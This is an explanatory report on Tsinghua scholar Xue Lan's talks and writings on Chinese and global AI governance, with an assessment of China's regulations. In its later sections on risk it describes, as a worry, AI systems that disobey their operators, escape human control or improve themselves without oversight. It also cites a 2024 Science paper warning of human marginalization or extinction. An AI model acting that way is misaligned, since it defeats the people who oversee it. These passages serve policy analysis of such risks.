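# Xue Lan's lectures and speeches on Chinese and global AI governance

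## Who is Xue Lan, and what records of his talks exist?

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing and an adviser to the Chinese government on artificial intelligence. He chairs the national expert committee that wrote principles for governing AI in 2019. He speaks often, in Chinese and English, about how governments should regulate AI and how rival countries might cooperate on it. Many of his recent statements are talks and interviews, so the evidence for his views is spread across videos, transcripts, translations and news reports of uneven quality.

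A few terms recur in that material. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Xue's recent example is Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, though experts do not agree on a test for it. WAIC, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, is a yearly gathering and exhibition in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech on 17 July 2026, a sign of the conference's political importance. The South China Morning Post's editorial *China’s vision for global AI governance is inclusive* (2026) discussed the occasion the next day. I-AIIG is Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads.

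### Career and current posts

Xue earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and taught at George Washington University before joining Tsinghua in 1996, according to his official Schwarzman College biography, *薛 澜*. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from associate dean to dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management. He researches science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance, though reporters sometimes mistake him for a computer scientist.

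Xue's background shows in his talks, where he tends to treat AI as one more technology that institutions must learn to absorb. In a 2026 speech at Tsinghua, which the English-language newsletter Pekingnology translated as *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he spends longer on the history of the car than on language models.

He is now dean of both I-AIIG and Schwarzman College, the home of an international master's programme at Tsinghua. The business daily 21st Century Business Herald (21世纪经济报道) introduced him with both titles on 20 November 2026, in *专访薛澜：AI治理是全球公共产品*. The Internet Governance Forum's profile *Mr. Lan Xue* lists him as an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident senior fellow of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He may also be an independent non-executive director of the computer maker Lenovo, though the evidence is weaker because it comes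 from a company directory, The Org's *Xue Lan*.

Introductions to Xue's talks often mention the United Nations, where he sits on the Committee of Experts on Public Administration. His current term runs until 31 July 2029. The committee's 24 members meet once a year in New York to advise the UN's Economic and Social Council. Xue joined in 2021 and serves in a personal capacity, according to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*.

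His place on the Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy, is less certain. The Secretary-General appointed him to the first panel in 2022 for a two-year term, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022). He was still on the panel in June 2025. The panel asked the UN that year to continue it beyond its mandate, in the IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025). Pekingnology's 2026 profile of Xue does not mention the role. His official biography calls him a "Member of the first Leadership Panel", which is the safe description.

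### The expert committee and its principles

Xue's standing in AI policy owes much to the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. China's Ministry of Science and Technology set it up in early 2019, two years after the government published a national plan for developing AI. Xue said in New America's *Translation* (2019) that the committee's task was to research policy recommendations and identify areas for international cooperation. He dated its founding to March, but *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February.

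Xue chaired the committee, which had seven members in June 2019. Four others came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The last two worked for companies, so industry helped write the principles it would have to follow. Zhou Bowen was at the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi was at Megvii, which is known for face recognition.

The committee published those principles on 17 June 2019. There are eight:

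- harmony and friendliness
- fairness and justice
- inclusivity and sharing
- respect for privacy
- security and controllability
- shared responsibility
- open collaboration
- agile governance, Xue's name for regulating quickly and revising often

The text under each heading is short but sometimes fairly specific. Under the principles, developers should remove bias from data and algorithms, people should have better ways to revoke permission to use their personal data, and AI systems should gradually become auditable and traceable. The final principle, written more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, includes continued research into the risks of "increasingly advanced AI".

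None of this is binding. The document says what the parties involved in AI "should" do, but it sets no penalties and names no one to enforce it. The committee can study, recommend and draft, but only the national legislature passes laws, and ministries and regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China issue binding measures under them. Xue later described the principles as general guidance that came before the laws.

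Their influence therefore depends on who chooses to adopt them. *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, Dou's (2020) report for the business news service Yicai, gives Xue's own assessment as committee chairman a year after the principles were published. He said that more AI companies had written internal policies based on them, but that firms needed to do more, especially on user privacy.

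Xue is a professor who chairs a ministry's advisory committee, so he is close to government but does not hold a regulator's powers. Outsiders often overstate the committee's authority. Liu called it "the AI branch of the Chinese government". Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash*, an article about a panel in Washington, grouped Xue with "Chinese AI governance officials".

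### A scholar and an adviser

The committee is one of Xue's several links to the state. His official biography lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. He also belonged to a separate AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which first met in November 2017. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a member who said the advisory committee's job was to give the government strategic guidance on AI, particularly on building the industry. *世界人工智能大会，将给世界带来什么？* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 看看新闻Knews, calls Xue a core designer of China's AI ethics norms, governance principles and development strategy.

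Xue knows at first hand how Chinese AI policy came about and what its makers wanted from it, which is rare among people who speak about the subject in English. But he helped build the system he describes, so his account is much better evidence of what the policy is for than of whether it works.

Xue's emphasis also varies with the setting. On 29 April 2026 he spoke by video link to a panel on the dangers of AI that US senator Bernie Sanders had convened on Capitol Hill. After outlining China's system, he conceded that "it still has weaknesses and problems here and there", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Three months later, in an interview with the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, he said of China's readiness to guide AI, "No other country is as proactive in this regard" (translated in Pekingnology,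 2026). The two remarks are compatible, but reading only one would give a lopsided idea of his view.

His writing for a Chinese audience has the same slant. In a signed essay of 8 October 2026, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The state and opportunities of global AI governance"), he criticises the UN, the international AI summits, the European Union and a leading technology power that he does not name. He does not criticise China, and he credits Xi with a systematic answer to the world's concerns. Such praise is expected from someone in Xue's position and is little evidence of his private judgement. His remarks are more informative when he adds a qualification or declines to give the answer a question invites.

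### The main talks and interviews

The essay is a recent and full statement of his views, but it is not a talk. There are several long recordings of him speaking. The China podcast Sinica recorded him at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in the summer of 2026. In The Trajectory's video *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, he answers questions from the American host Daniel Faggella. Carnegie Council's *Lan Xue* page links to a podcast of a 2021 online event. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025* (2025) is a full transcript of a Leadership Panel session in Norway. The table also includes AI for Good, a yearly UN summit on AI in Geneva.

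| Date | Occasion and place | Language | Record | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Dou for Yicai | English | Reporter's summary | Companies' use of the 2019 principles |
| 29 March 2021 | Carnegie Council event, online | English | Podcast | Linking AI governance initiatives |
| July 2024 | WAIC, Shanghai | – | Conference session | Global AI governance |
| 26 June 2025 | Internet Governance Forum, Norway | English | Full transcript | Future of the forum |
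| July 2025 | AI for Good, Geneva | – | Conference session | Global AI governance |
| July 2025 | WAIC, Shanghai | – | Conference session | AI safety and governance |
| Undated | The Trajectory, online | English | Video and podcast | Coordination before AGI |
| 29 April 2026 | Capitol Hill panel, Washington | English | Livestream; Pekingnology transcript | AI risk, regulation, cooperation |
| Summer 2026 | Sinica, Dalian | English | Podcast recorded live | Agile governance |
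| July 2026 | People's Daily, at WAIC, Shanghai | Chinese | Edited interview; Pekingnology translation | AI risks, China's role |
| Published 30 July 2026 | Tsinghua conference on the digital economy | Chinese | Speech text; Pekingnology translation he revised | AI's use in society |
| 20 November 2026 | 21st Century Business Herald, on the APEC summit | Chinese | Video with short introduction | AI governance as a public good |

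A dash marks a language that remains unconfirmed.

### How far to trust each kind of record

Video and audio are the best evidence because they keep the hesitations and the question that prompted each answer. The text accompanying a recording may not be in Xue's own words. Sinica's host called him an architect of agile governance, and Faggella summed up his position as an "adaptive network" of institutions. The APEC interview comes with a few introductory sentences and no transcript, so the headline's claim that AI governance is a global public good may be an editor's summary of a longer statement.

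A full transcript is nearly as good a record of his words, but it can get the surrounding facts wrong. Pekingnology dates the Capitol Hill panel to "Friday (April 30)", but it took place on the evening of Wednesday 29 April, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported from Washington. Time zones probably explain part of the error, since it was already 7 a.m. on 30 April for the Chinese guests.

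I-AIIG has published a written version of the same remarks, which differs slightly from the transcript. In the transcript, Xue mentions that he and his fellow panellist Zeng Yi had worked together on the committee behind the 2019 principles. The institute wrote only that China developed them, so the transcript is the more useful source on Xue's personal role.

News reports of the panel are less exact than the transcript. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quoted Xue as saying "The first thing we have to change" is the story of an AI race between the United States and China. In the transcript, he says "I think the first thing we may have to change". Leaving out "I think" and "may" made his suggestion sound like a demand.

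Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine on US foreign policy, called Xue "an AI professor" and reported that he found the world "not very effective" in dealing with AI's threats, including existential risk and rapid job loss. Xue did say "not very effective", but he was talking about international efforts to manage AI risks in general and mentioned neither example in that answer. A summary like this can show that a talk happened and roughly what it was about, but it is not enough to establish what Xue thinks about a particular danger.

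Xue reviewed and revised the English translation of the Tsinghua speech, so its wording has his approval to a degree that no other translation in the table does. His revisions also mean that it may differ from what he said when he gave the speech. He did not catch every error in the translation. The text dates Ford's introduction of the Model T to 1913, but the car had been on sale since 1908.

Edited interviews need the most care, especially the one in People's Daily. Its interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, offers many opinions, and Xue often accepts them only in part. When Yang mentions the argument that AI companies should pay users for their data, Xue replies that data, unlike oil, does not run out. He accepts that some of the concern is legitimate and says that AI companies should not keep all the wealth, but he never says that they should pay users. When Yang suggests that a partnership with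 AI would mean recognising it as an agent in its own right, Xue calls this "a likely point of contention" and says that people must keep ultimate control.

At one point Yang uses the words "As you have just said" to credit Xue with the claim that China's conduct reflects the Communist Party's deep concern for humanity. In the printed text, Xue had spoken of China's responsibility as a major country but had not yet mentioned the party, so a careless reader could quote Yang's claim as Xue's.

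His reports of other people's opinions cause a similar problem. Late in the interview, he says that a growing number of people in the industry are asking whether to pause frontier AI. Yang asks whether a pause could work. Xue answers by describing the danger of AI that improves itself without human engineers, but he takes no position on a pause.

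## How does he say AI should be regulated, and does China do it that way?

Xue wants governments to write AI rules quickly, accept gaps in the first version and fill them later. He calls this agile governance and presents China as practising it. The advice is reasonable, but the term describes some Chinese rules much better than others.

### Why rules fall behind

In spring 2024, Xue listed obstacles to regulating AI at the China Development Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and executives in Beijing. Shortly afterwards, on 1 April, he gave a keynote speech at a Chinese conference on the digital economy. Although the speech was called "The Governance Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Development", much of it concerned the weaknesses of Chinese industry. He said China had more than 130 large language models, but many were repackaged versions of foreign open-source ones. The newsletter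 Geopolitechs (2024) translated parts of both talks.

The most familiar is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than rules can follow. A law has to go through rounds of debate, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Xue told Sinica's host Kaiser Kuo in *Agile Governance* (2026) that the interval between new frontier models had shrunk from about half a year to as little as a few weeks. He thinks AI is unusual both in how fast it changes and in touching every part of the economy at once.

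Another problem is that companies may not know what worries the government, and the government may not know what risks a new product brings. Xue called this "joint ignorance" in Geneva in July 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance* (2025). He said regulators tend to assume that companies understand the risks, but the companies his team interviewed for case studies did not understand them either. If he is right, making companies disclose more, which is the usual remedy for an ill-informed regulator, will not help much.

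He also said that misusing AI is cheap, while preventing misuse is hard and, in the translation, costs far more than "the potential harm it might cause". He probably meant that defenders have to spend far more than attackers, because the literal wording is an argument against prevention: nobody should spend more on stopping a harm than the harm would cost. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist on the Geneva panel, made the same point about cybersecurity, where she expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near future.

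Faster rule-making can only solve part of this, because even a ministry that can publish a rule in three months cannot require a safety test that doesn't exist yet. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes Xue on the pacing problem and describes two more lags. Safety research trails behind what AI can do, and an international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years to develop.

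### What agile governance means

Jerry Jie Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* traces the term "agile governance" to a World Economic Forum white paper of January 2018, seventeen months before Xue's committee included it among its eight principles. The Forum used it to mean "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policy-making" in which governments share the work with many other groups. The Chinese government has since used the term in its proposals for global AI governance.

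Xue's contribution was to turn this rather vague ideal into advice that a regulator could follow. It has three parts.

Xue says the government has to regulate AI quickly, knowing that there may be "some holes here and there", as he told the Capitol Hill panel, and update the rules later. He told Kuo that a public policy scholar would normally want regulators to study all the evidence, close every gap, consult experts and stakeholders, and go through due process, but by the time they finish, the technology has changed.

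Xue also says officials and companies should give up the "game of cat and mouse", in which companies hide problems and officials hunt for them. Since neither side knows the risks, he says, they should look for them together. His idea is narrower than the Forum's because it gives no role to citizens, courts or outside researchers, at least when he describes it briefly.

The last part concerns punishment, and the two written records of the panel differ on Xue's wording. In Pekingnology's transcript, he advises against heavy punishment "when it may not work". *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from his own Institute for AI International Governance, has "when nudge may work", where a nudge is a mild prompt that leaves the company free to choose. Both versions make an exception for clear danger to the public interest.

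Hardly anyone favours punishments that do not work, so the transcript's wording commits him to very little. He probably meant what the institute's version says, that a regulator should try mild measures first even where a large fine would also work. The phrases sound alike, so a transcriber could easily have misheard "nudge", and the outline of the Sinica episode lists "light-touch tools" as the third element.

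The scheme's weak point is its assumption that mistakes can be repaired. That is usually possible with a misleading chatbot or a badly drafted filing rule, but it may not be with an AI system that people can no longer stop, a danger Xue takes seriously. His exception for clear danger does not obviously help, because he also says that nobody can see the risks well in advance, and by the time such a danger is clear, it may be too late to fix.

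### Building the rules in stages

Xue pairs agile governance with what he calls adaptive governance, which means building rules in stages and learning from each. He told the Capitol Hill panel that China was not trying to create an overarching system "in a single stroke". In his account, it started with the 2019 principles, which offered general guidance. Laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity then gave AI companies a legal framework. Regulators later wrote rules for particular technologies, such as generative AI, and companies added voluntary commitments.

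This account simplifies what happened. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the principles. The government also once planned to have a single AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft for submission to the legislature, but the 2025 plan left it out. Some of what Xue presents as a method looks more like a change of plan, although an adaptive government is supposed to change its plans.

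The single law is now back on the agenda. In its March 2026 work report, the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation, China Daily reported. The State Council's plan in May called for faster work on a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, also promised faster work and said the law would draw on China's experience so far. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which covered the announcement, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Three days later the legislature's standing committee passed several laws, but none of those listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was about AI.

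China is also adding AI rules to other laws. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, submitted in August, would create safety rules for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). Cities and provinces are writing AI laws too, which *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state magazine Liaowang, treats as exploratory work for later national rules.

Chinese scholars disagree about whether this should lead to a comprehensive AI law. Yao Xu of Fudan University said in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that an all-encompassing law is "by no means the best path". He prefers to adjust the existing rules quickly. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University told China Daily in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) that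 they want rules for each sector first and a comprehensive law when conditions allow. Xue's remark about a single stroke is compatible with either view.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

Xue's example of a rule written for a new technology is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and took public comments for a month. Seven government departments issued the final text in July, and it came into force on 15 August.

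| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models not offered to the public | No express exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more so |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no three-month limit |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fines of its own |
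| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Same duty |

The first four changes fit Xue's account well. The regulator moved fast, listened to objections and dropped demands that no developer could have met, because nobody can guarantee the accuracy of the huge text collections that language models learn from. It also gave up its own fines, although penalties under other laws still applied and officials could suspend a service.

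The final text kept the political duty, so AI services may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image, among other things. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice the filing works much like a licence, because a company needs it before launching such a service to the public.

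In February 2024 a national standards committee published more detailed technical requirements. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of acceptable questions, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in 2025. Xue thinks labels and watermarks are far from enough to counter deepfake fraud, according to the summary of a television interview in Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？* (2026).

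In 2026 regulators added measures on chatbots that imitate human companions. The standards committee's broader safety framework, which is guidance rather than law, reached version 3.0 in September, two years after the first version (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

So Chinese regulators do revise their rules, but mainly by adding documents around the 2023 measures. The filing system has changed less, even though the measures are called interim and were three years old by 2026. Yao said that year that nearly 800 models had gone through the system and that whether it needed reform was "worth discussing".

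### Companies as partners

Xue argues for working with companies partly by pointing to other industries. At the 2024 Forum he suggested that AI companies learn from the self-regulation of civil aviation and nuclear power. In the 2026 television interview he added the example of computer chips, where rivals such as Samsung and Intel did basic research together in the 1990s, then competed on products. He believes AI companies could agree on safety standards in the same way, and in Geneva he proposed collecting their best practices into global standards.

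The nuclear example is the most useful, though it does not show that companies can regulate themselves without government oversight. American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They had a strong motive, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all, and a government regulator could close their plants. The chip example is weaker because joint research saved those companies money, whereas safety work may delay an AI company's product while a rival releases its own.

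In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of voluntary AI safety commitments, and companies signed an updated version at WAIC in July 2025. Xue told the Capitol Hill panel that "we organized" the companies that signed. He had therefore helped to arrange what he was describing as part of China's system, though his institute's version of the answer leaves this out. He did not name any company that had changed a product because of the commitments, or any penalty for breaking them. The commitments may still be worth having, because outsiders can check whether companies keep them if the companies publish enough information.

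### Did the 2021 crackdown fit?

The campaign against technology companies that peaked in 2021 is the hardest case for Xue's account. Regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan that April. In July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company sold shares in New York. The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal?* (2021) counted at least 17 areas under pressure at once and asked whether the actions had a common framework or were "too opaque to tell".

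Kuo raised the crackdown with Xue in Dalian, and in his outline the choice is between "failure of the model, or agility of a different kind". Judged by Xue's three parts, failure seems closer. The campaign was fast, but officials did not treat the companies as partners, and the penalties were heavy. One could defend it under the exception for clear danger to the public interest, since regulators accused companies of abusing market power and mishandling data. But an exception covering 17 areas at once would leave little of the rule.

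A better defence is that the campaign was aimed at internet platforms, not at AI, and that the government learned from it. The government softened its draft generative AI rules two years later, which is some evidence that it did learn. Xue has acknowledged that unpredictable policy does harm. In remarks translated by Geopolitechs, he listed worries about unstable capital market policy among the reasons Chinese investors think short-term, and he wanted AI governance to be "predictable" as well as agile.

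### Censorship, enforcement and legal certainty

Xue seldom discusses censorship directly. When Sanders asked what China was doing about AI and children's mental health, Xue spoke mostly about rules on information, some to make online content safe for children and for "social safety", and newer ones against fake news. His fellow panellist Zeng Yi brought up the measures that limit emotionally close interactions between human-like chatbots and children.

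Chinese AI regulation is closely tied to control of what people read. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that controlling information was a central goal of the country's first three major AI regulations, though he stressed that they did much else. This complicates Xue's description of regulation as a partnership, because a company can negotiate over the quality of its training data but not over criticism of the Communist Party. To be safe, it may refuse more than the law requires.

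In other areas, critics worry the rules are too soft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that recent measures gave the Chinese public little protection and mainly signalled support for the industry. She warned that this leniency could let dangers build up until they caused accidents. If she is right, agile governance is biased towards companies, because regulators hear from them constantly but hear from the people their products harm only after the harm has happened.

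Zhi and Dai are more sympathetic to the system but also see gaps in it. They want the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment raised from administrative regulations to higher-level law, so that they carry more authority and are easier to enforce. They also say the law should define whether the developer, the company offering the service or the user is liable when something goes wrong. Xue's light penalties make this more pressing, because an injured person needs a clear right to sue if the state rarely punishes.

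Artemis Seaford, who works on safety at a technology start-up, told the Geneva panel that most smart companies want regulation but dread unpredictable and conflicting rules. She asked for clear limits on well-understood harms such as scams and deepfakes, with a clear statement of who is responsible for upholding them, and favoured gradual, revisable policy for dangers that nobody yet understands. She improves on Xue's general advice by distinguishing where rules should become stable from where they should keep changing.

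### Could democracies do the same?

The European Union is usually described as strict, the United States as permissive, and China as somewhere between them. The EU passed one comprehensive law, the AI Act, which took more than three years from proposal to adoption. It entered into force in August 2024 and was under revision less than 20 months later (Fudan University, 2026). Yao calls it a cautionary example because such a large law is hard to adjust, but he thinks China could borrow the way it sorts AI uses by level of risk.

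Xue's October essay is harsher, describing the EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk systems to the end of 2027 as a retreat under competitive pressure. That is partly true, but Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives a more practical reason: some of the standards companies needed in order to comply were unfinished. Xue himself recommends postponing rules that nobody can yet follow, so he can hardly praise China for revising its rules and fault Europe for doing the same. The Act was also designed to take effect in stages. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August of that year, according to University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026).

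The United States has no comparable federal law, but *How Wide is the Atlantic* (Charumbira, 2026) lists state laws passed despite a presidential order meant to override them. California requires transparency from frontier developers, New York also requires incident reporting, and Illinois requires independent safety audits, which go further than the voluntary promises Xue described in China. These differences between states are the fragmentation Seaford complained of, but they also let one state learn from another's mistakes.

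Democracies could therefore adopt much of what Xue proposes. A legislature can pass a short law, give an agency power to update the technical details and set a date for review. But it could not easily match China's speed. Chinese ministries can issue binding measures within months, and Chinese courts do not strike them down. In Europe and America, companies and citizens can challenge a hasty rule in court, and agencies usually have to show that they considered objections. Xue described this slow process to Kuo as the problem, but it also lets people outside the government and the companies find flaws in a rule before it takes effect.

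## What does he expect AI to do to society, and what dangers does he fear?

Xue expects AI to change society more slowly than the companies building it predict. He also fears that people could lose control of it before governments can react. He tends to make the first argument when discussing the economy and the second when discussing safety, so a listener can easily hear only one of them.

### What cars needed besides engines

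In his 2026 speech at Tsinghua's digital economy conference, Xue criticized technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path and society must adapt. He sees it in predictions that AGI will arrive within two or three years and inevitably bring trillions of dollars in growth. He says, in Pekingnology's translation, that few sectors outside a select group have made much progress with AI and that many companies have invested heavily for disappointing returns.

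He gives two examples of what holds AI back. Reports suggested years ago that it could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still have to decide who is responsible when a patient's life is at stake. When his group went on a research trip to the United States, officials at California's Public Utilities Commission told them that self-driving technology was ready, particularly for long-haul trucks on simple routes. The officials did not expect companies to adopt it quickly, because truck drivers' unions strongly opposed it.

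Xue prefers the idea of coevolution, in which technology and society shape each other, and his main example is the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were status symbols for the rich, and most people still relied on horses.

Cars became part of everyday life between about 1910 and 1945. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, and the United States began developing highways in 1916. Drivers making longer journeys needed petrol stations, and families who could not pay in cash needed loans. Accidents made driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws necessary.

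After the Second World War, cars changed society. American families moved to the suburbs, shopping centres followed them, and demand for oil altered relations between countries.

Xue compares today's language models to the engines of early cars. For AI to become as useful as cars, he says, it needs physical infrastructure, including chips, data centres, good data, fast networks and electricity. It also needs institutions, such as audits, certification, and rules on who owns data and who is liable when a system fails. Organisations and culture have to change too, because a company that merely adds AI to its existing procedures will gain little. Companies have to redesign the work, and people need training and reasons to trust the technology.

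He thinks China has an advantage in trust, because surveys find its public unusually positive about AI. He told People's Daily that people in Europe and the United States remember how painful the early industrial revolutions were, whereas new technologies were already mature when they reached China. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that most Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive alongside rising incomes.

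The history of the car is a better guide to AI's adoption than to its safety. Americans had been driving for more than half a century before a 1966 federal law led to national safety standards, and by then more than a million people had died on the roads. Society could learn from those deaths because each accident was limited, but Xue most fears an AI failure that nobody would get the chance to learn from.

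### Is adoption really slow?

Xue made a similar argument in June 2026 at Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian where he also spoke to Kuo. TMTPost's *薛澜达沃斯警示* (2026), a short Chinese news item, paraphrases him as saying that the race between frontier models gets too much attention and the slow spread of AI too little. He reportedly said that companies and universities were adopting AI far more slowly than expected. The item sums this up with the Chinese idiom "loud thunder, small raindrops".

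It gives no figures, but the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies broadly supports him. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly in at least one part of the business, yet almost two-thirds had not begun to extend it across the whole organisation. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were much more capable by mid-2026, so the survey can't establish what was true then. Agents may also require less reorganisation than chatbots did, because they can operate a company's existing software.

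Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, by contrast told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that AI had already moved from innovation into large-scale industrial use. He and Xue may be measuring different things. Xue's claim is about changes in how hospitals and factories work, which can be rare even when AI has a vast number of users.

Whether AI's spread is "slow" also depends on what it is compared with. The car, Xue's example, took about half a century to remake American suburbs, while ChatGPT was less than four years old when he spoke in Dalian. A few weeks later he told People's Daily that a new technology can now "arrive like a tsunami", leaving society little time to adapt. His remarks are consistent if AI is spreading more slowly than its promoters promised but still too fast for institutions to keep up.

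### Kinds of risk

In the same interview, translated by Pekingnology, Xue divides AI's dangers into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, by which he means AI's effects on different parts of society. He calls loss of control "the most concerning one". He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, while systemic risk is only starting because AI is not yet used throughout society.

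In his speech of April 2024, which Geopolitechs translated, he had sorted the dangers by who or what would suffer.

| Level in April 2024 | His examples | Closest class in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Discrimination, false information, loss of privacy, forgery | Mostly misuse |
| Society | Changes in jobs and incomes, inequality, energy use | Systemic risk |
| National security | Social stability, military uses | None |
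| Human survival | AGI that nobody can control | Loss of control |

The newer scheme is more useful to a regulator because it separates risks by cause, and each cause may need a different rule. A rule against fraud, for example, will not stop a system that disobeys its operators. But the scheme has no obvious place for military AI, which a government may use exactly as intended. The other big change is timing. In 2024 Xue asked whether AGI might become uncontrollable "one day", and by 2026 he thought the risk had begun to emerge.

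Some evidence supports putting loss of control first. Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that evaluates models, announced in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates", according to a headline in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

Yicai's summary of his August television interview includes an example of misuse, a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 in which criminals used AI-generated images of executives to persuade an employee to transfer about HK$200 million.

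The systemic effects are harder to identify. In the Tsinghua speech, Xue cites the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane's observation that earlier machines mainly affected manual workers, while AI may replace some professional work. He also worries about "cognitive offloading", in which people let a machine think for them. He told People's Daily that those who learn to master the tools, and remain curious and creative, need not lose these qualities. This is sensible advice for an individual, but it depends on people choosing effort over convenience, and he does not explain why most would.

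According to Yicai's summary, he also said that machines may never fully replace the combination of empathy, curiosity, taste, judgement and creativity. He seems to mean the combination as a whole, which is more cautious than saying that AI cannot be creative.

### How loss of control became his main worry

In the April 2024 speech, Xue said that in 2020 some technical experts thought it was too early to discuss governing AI, and "we weren't as concerned" about AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, he said, many experts concluded that AGI might come much sooner than they had expected.

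This describes the mainstream, but a small group of Chinese scientists was already worried in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of China's AI safety institute (2025). Xue's committee had also called for research on advanced AI in 2019, but he does not seem to have been among the first to speak of extinction. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named the Chinese experts who had signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning that May: Zhang Yaqin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, who later joined Xue on the Capitol Hill panel.

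By 2026 Xue was worried more specifically about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors in a repeating cycle with little or no human involvement. According to Yicai, he considers AI unlike nuclear weapons because people know exactly what those weapons do, while much about AI is unknown. He thinks AI could well begin to evolve by itself and that the danger would be uncontrollable beyond some critical line.

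Such warnings were no longer unusual in China. Xi had told WAIC that July that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that version 3.0 of China's safety framework warned that AI might show a self-accelerating trend. Chinese AI safety research had also grown, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026, according to a Concordia database cited in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

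Xue therefore took little political risk by discussing loss of control in People's Daily two weeks after Xi did. A paper he signed in 2024 is better evidence of how seriously he takes the danger, because its demands were specific and would be costly to meet.

### What he signed in 2024

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in the journal Science on 20 May 2024. Xue was one of its 25 authors, along with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They warned that companies might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and that this could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

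The authors estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to:

- give outside auditors full access to frontier models from the start of development
- monitor the use of supercomputers and require companies to report incidents
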